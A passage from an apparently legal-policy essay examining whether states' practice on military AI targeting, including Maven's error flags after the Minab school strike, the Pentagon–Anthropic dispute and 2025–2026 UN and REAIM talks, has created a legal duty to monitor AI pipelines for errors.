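| State or alliance | Binding rule | Policy | Public statement | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Custom | Ethical principles (2020); "AI-first" strategy (2026) | Humans decide what to strike | Added error flags to Maven after Minab |
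| Israel | Custom | Analysts must examine each target independently | AI tools aid analysts and do not replace them | Disputed accounts of checks lasting seconds |
| United Kingdom | Protocol I and custom | "Appropriate human oversight" | Supports human control suited to the context | Tested a faster targeting system |
| Australia | Protocol I and custom | March 2026 policy on responsible AI | Did not join a 42-state call for "meaningful human control" | An officer describes a lack of procedures for allies' AI tools |
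| NATO | Its members' obligations | Principles of responsible use | Humans remain responsible | Bought a version of Maven |
| China | Protocol I and custom | 2021 position paper on military AI | Weapons should stay under human control | Demonstrated drone swarms |

None of the binding rules mentions logs or error reports.

### The United States

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. The directive binds the department's staff but is not international law. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so an agent that only prepares target files for an officer probably falls outside it.

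The strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 puts more weight on speed. In it, he calls for an "AI-first" force and for the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he directs officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. These aims don't rule out fault tests, but a force that changes models this often has to repeat its tests just as often. If a contract permits any lawful use, the law becomes the main limit on what the military does with a model, so it matters more whether the law requires error monitoring.

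The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was about such limits, and the government refused to accept any. President Trump ended federal use of Claude on 27 February. A California court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington refused its request for an emergency stay on 8 April, as The Cove recounts. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

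The ruling could affect who keeps error logs, although neither side's main demand concerned them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The firm adds that a Californian court had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. A government that distrusts its supplier in this way is unlikely to want the supplier to run monitors inside a targeting pipeline, because the monitors need continuing access to the model or its records. The government could keep the logs itself, using ordinary software around the model.

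The dispute also shows that a force may have to replace a model suddenly. The article on The Cove cites the dispute in suggesting that the Australian Defence Department publish a rule on when changing the model in a decision support system requires another legal review.

The most concrete reported practice followed the strike on the school in Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which retells reporting by Bloomberg, says that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have made dozens of changes to the system. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Analysts also get more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets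 before a commander authorises a strike.

These changes resemble several precautions that could have caught the error at Minab. The open-source material may be the most valuable, since a school's own website does not repeat the mistake in the military's database. However, Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases, so if it flags a school and nobody updates the record, the next system will read the same false label. It is also not publicly known whether a flag blocks a target file or whether an officer can dismiss it, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts before Minab.

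The changes count as state practice, but officials have stated no legal reason for them. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide on strikes, but that concerns who is responsible, not whether there is a duty to detect errors. The reporting does not suggest that officials considered the error flags legally required.

### Israel, Britain and Australia

Israel has said more publicly about the role of its software than about its reliability. In 2024 the IDF described its systems as "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It acknowledged that Lavender exists and called the figures in +972's investigation baseless. Israel is in effect claiming that people catch the software's mistakes, since the directives also require an independent examination of each target. This does not establish that the software records or reports those mistakes.

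The article on The Cove argues that the IDF's procedures were inadequate for the pace of work if +972's account is true, and that if the IDF's account is true, they were adequate but not documented well enough to withstand an independent review. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the IDF may have classified records. Still, other states can learn little about what Israel considers lawful practice from records that no outside body can examine.

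In Britain, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch reports that they presented it as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. As with Maven, the published measure of success is speed. A buyer could also ask how many wrong entries reached an approved target during the exercise.

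Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness under domestic and international law, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. According to an article on The Cove, the policy does not yet define an operational standard for an officer who receives a recommendation from an AI system, though the department is reviewing its more detailed doctrine.

The article gives the example of an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike. An ally owns the model and employed the analysts who spent 16 hours recording the target's movements. The officer has never met the analysts and cannot fully audit the model. Protocol I still binds Australia, but the logs that could show a failed search may be on another country's computers. An Australian monitoring duty would therefore be of limited use in joint operations unless allies agreed to share error reports.

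The article also suggests procedures for units to try. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and a data provenance flag, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A separate warning would appear if the provenance was unknown, an ally had supplied the data or somebody had recently updated the model. The warning would not stop the strike, but it would change what the unit must document and when it must hold a review. These are good ways to make uncertainty visible, but a warning that never stops a strike has the same weakness as the alerts before Minab. They are one officer's proposals for discussion, not evidence of what Australia does.

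### NATO and China

NATO members adopted their Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. One principle requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The principles are policy, and NATO cannot amend the law of war for its members. But the principles could influence practice if NATO wrote them into its contracts, as it could have done when it bought its version of Maven in 2025.

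There is much less public information on China. Its December 2021 position paper called for better safety assessment of military AI and for weapons that people control and can suspend at any time, but it did not commit China to logging errors. Human Rights Watch says that China has publicly demonstrated concepts for drone swarms, which reveals little about how its forces check target files. Chinese forces may have such checks, but without public evidence nobody can count them towards customary international law.

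### What the texts require on audit and traceability

Several official texts do mention audits or traceability, often in language that sounds close to a requirement for logs.

| Text | Wording | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department's ethical principles, 2020 | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation" | Policy |
| NATO's principles, 2021 | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures | Policy |
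| British defence AI policy, 2022 | "mechanisms to enable this understanding made an explicit part of system design" | Policy |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Methods, data sources and documentation "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Non-binding declaration |
| Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit, 2024 | Personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" | Non-binding declaration |

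Most of this wording concerns how people design and document a system. A ministry could keep excellent records of its agent's training data and test results without recording that last night's search for clinics timed out. The Seoul wording comes closer to covering such a failure because it refers to outputs. An officer who traces "No protected sites within 300 metres" back to its source needs to find a completed search. But the Seoul wording does not specify what a system should record, how long anyone should keep the record, or who should receive an alert.

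The Political Declaration, which the United States launched, goes furthest towards error monitoring. It expressly includes decision support systems, so it covers agents that prepare target files. It recommends safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and, for systems that keep learning or updating, processes such as monitoring to ensure that safety features have not degraded. More than 50 states have endorsed it. However, it only sets out what states "should" do, and it is expressly not legally binding.

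### Talks at the UN and the military AI summits

The UN General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on military uses of AI, some limited to autonomous weapons or nuclear command systems. A broader 2024 resolution, which the United States voted for, affirmed that international law applies to matters governed by it throughout the life cycle of military AI. This wording only slightly supports the view that the duty to take precautions covers software development, because the phrase "matters governed by it" leaves open whether Article 57 governs a database connector.

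The Assembly adopted another broad text, Resolution 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to five. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States changed sides and voted no, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The states in favour voted mainly for further discussion. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and a vote to discuss risks is weak evidence that a state thinks it must already log errors.

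The first UN meeting on AI in the military domain took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea suggested that states use the following months to prepare ideas for the General Assembly.

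A separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) has lost support among the largest military powers. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint a year later. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch thinks the "high-level and abstract language" about responsibility in such texts may obscure states' existing obligations under international law.

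Global diplomatic efforts still grew in breadth and depth during 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research launched a forum on military AI and began work on guidelines for companies. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that companies' design decisions help determine whether military AI is reliable and can comply with the law. The institute's new AI centre has funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). The guidelines will be voluntary, but they could include a standard for reporting failed searches, which suppliers could build into their products without waiting for a treaty.

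The only talks with a realistic prospect of producing binding rules are about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In early September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was a review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty, to be completed within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

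After an all-night session, the UN arms conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. By campaigners' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

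The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen either positively or negatively (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered most targeting agents, because the talks do not cover software that only prepares options for a person to approve, and official documents describe targeting agents that way. A state could ban every autonomous weapon and still bomb a clinic because a database was down. The UN discussions on military AI cover such agents but have produced no obligations.

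If existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as Russia argues, its general duties must cover the problems that a new treaty would otherwise address. A state that opposes new rules on this ground can hardly also claim that the duty to verify a target does not extend to the software that assembles the evidence. To defend that narrow reading, it would have to explain how existing law deals with errors that the officer cannot see.

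### What campaigners and scholars want

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It says states should require "predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability in all systems" before lifting the moratorium. The organization regards military AI as a set of networked, layered and sometimes interdependent systems rather than a single weapon. On that understanding, traceability would cover both the connector that turns an error into an empty list and the language model that reads the list.

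Human Rights Watch also argues that if a force chooses an AI-enabled method of warfare that shortens the time for verification, it can't legally use the lack of time as an excuse for omitting precautions. This is persuasive when the force also chose the date and pace of its attacks, but less so when the enemy is about to fire rockets, because the force would have to hurry even without the software.

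In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) take a similar position on behalf of Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. They want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until new rules are in place. The rules "should require traceability, and transparency from states" about the targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. Guyot and Moyes reject the argument that AI might better protect civilians because, in their view, the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a fair reason to demand evidence of the benefits, but it would not justify refusing an automatic date comparison that demonstrably keeps schools off target lists.

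The ICRC takes a more limited approach to decision support. It accepts that careful use may help armed forces comply with the law, for example by gathering open-source information about where civilians are. Its 16 preliminary recommendations include rigorous testing, reliable data, reviews after attacks, and a real ability for users to challenge the software's output. An officer can't challenge the output without seeing how old the evidence is and whether each search ran, so following this last recommendation would require much of what instrumentation provides, although the ICRC presents the recommendation as advice.

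When campaigners ask for a new rule on traceability, opponents can reply that nobody would need one if the law already required it. Human Rights Watch tries to avoid this objection by asking states both to clarify how existing duties apply and to identify where new law is necessary. This is a reasonable answer, since states often settle arguments about the details of an existing duty by writing it down. But it means that support for a new treaty is not necessarily support for the broad reading of Article 57.

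The US Congress could obtain better evidence than the public record provides. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The answers could also matter for customary international law. If an official testified that the law required the changes to Maven, that would be direct evidence of *opinio juris*, but testimony that the changes were good practice would be evidence against it.

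### Has practice changed the law?

The record does not support a customary rule that requires armed forces to monitor AI pipelines for errors. Many states have endorsed auditable or traceable AI in general terms, but very few have publicly described a system for reporting failed searches. The states with the most relevant experience do not agree even on the general approach. The United States, Israel and Russia all voted against a resolution that mainly continued a discussion. The most specific practice, the changes to Maven, comes from one state and became known through the press. The texts that mention audits are policies or non-binding declarations, so they do not show that states believe they are legally bound, as a customary rule requires.

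The argument from treaty interpretation is slightly stronger because it starts from an existing duty, but it has a similar gap. Australia and most NATO members, including Britain, are parties to the Protocol, and their policies favour AI that people can understand and check. To establish an agreed interpretation, these states would have to connect such checks to Article 57, and the other parties, including Russia and China, would have to accept the connection. A British policy document cannot establish how the treaty's roughly 175 parties interpret it, but a court could still use the document as supporting evidence that the broad reading is workable.

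The obvious explanation for the voluntary language is that states want the benefits of safeguards without the legal duty. They have good reasons to word their statements carefully. In 2006, senior lawyers from the US State and Defense Departments criticised the ICRC's study of customary law for relying too heavily on military manuals, which may reflect policy rather than a sense of legal obligation. If every voluntary safeguard became a duty, legal advisers might recommend fewer. A state may also sincerely believe that error flags are wise but optional.

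The objection is strong against the claim that a new rule has emerged. A state cannot create *opinio juris* by accident, and nobody should infer it from a document in which the state expressly denies any legal obligation. The policy label also matters in practice, because a government can withdraw a policy much more easily than it can escape a legal duty, as the end of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme showed.

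However, what a state calls a precaution has little bearing on whether it is feasible, and Article 57 and the corresponding customary rule already require feasible precautions. A force that has installed software to flag contradictions in its target files has shown that it can do so, whatever its motive. Central Command's changes were in place less than seven months after Minab. In a later war, American officials would find it hard to argue that such checks were technically impossible, though they could still argue that a particular check took too long or raised too many false alarms. The American example would prove much less about what is feasible for a poorer force with no comparable software or engineers.
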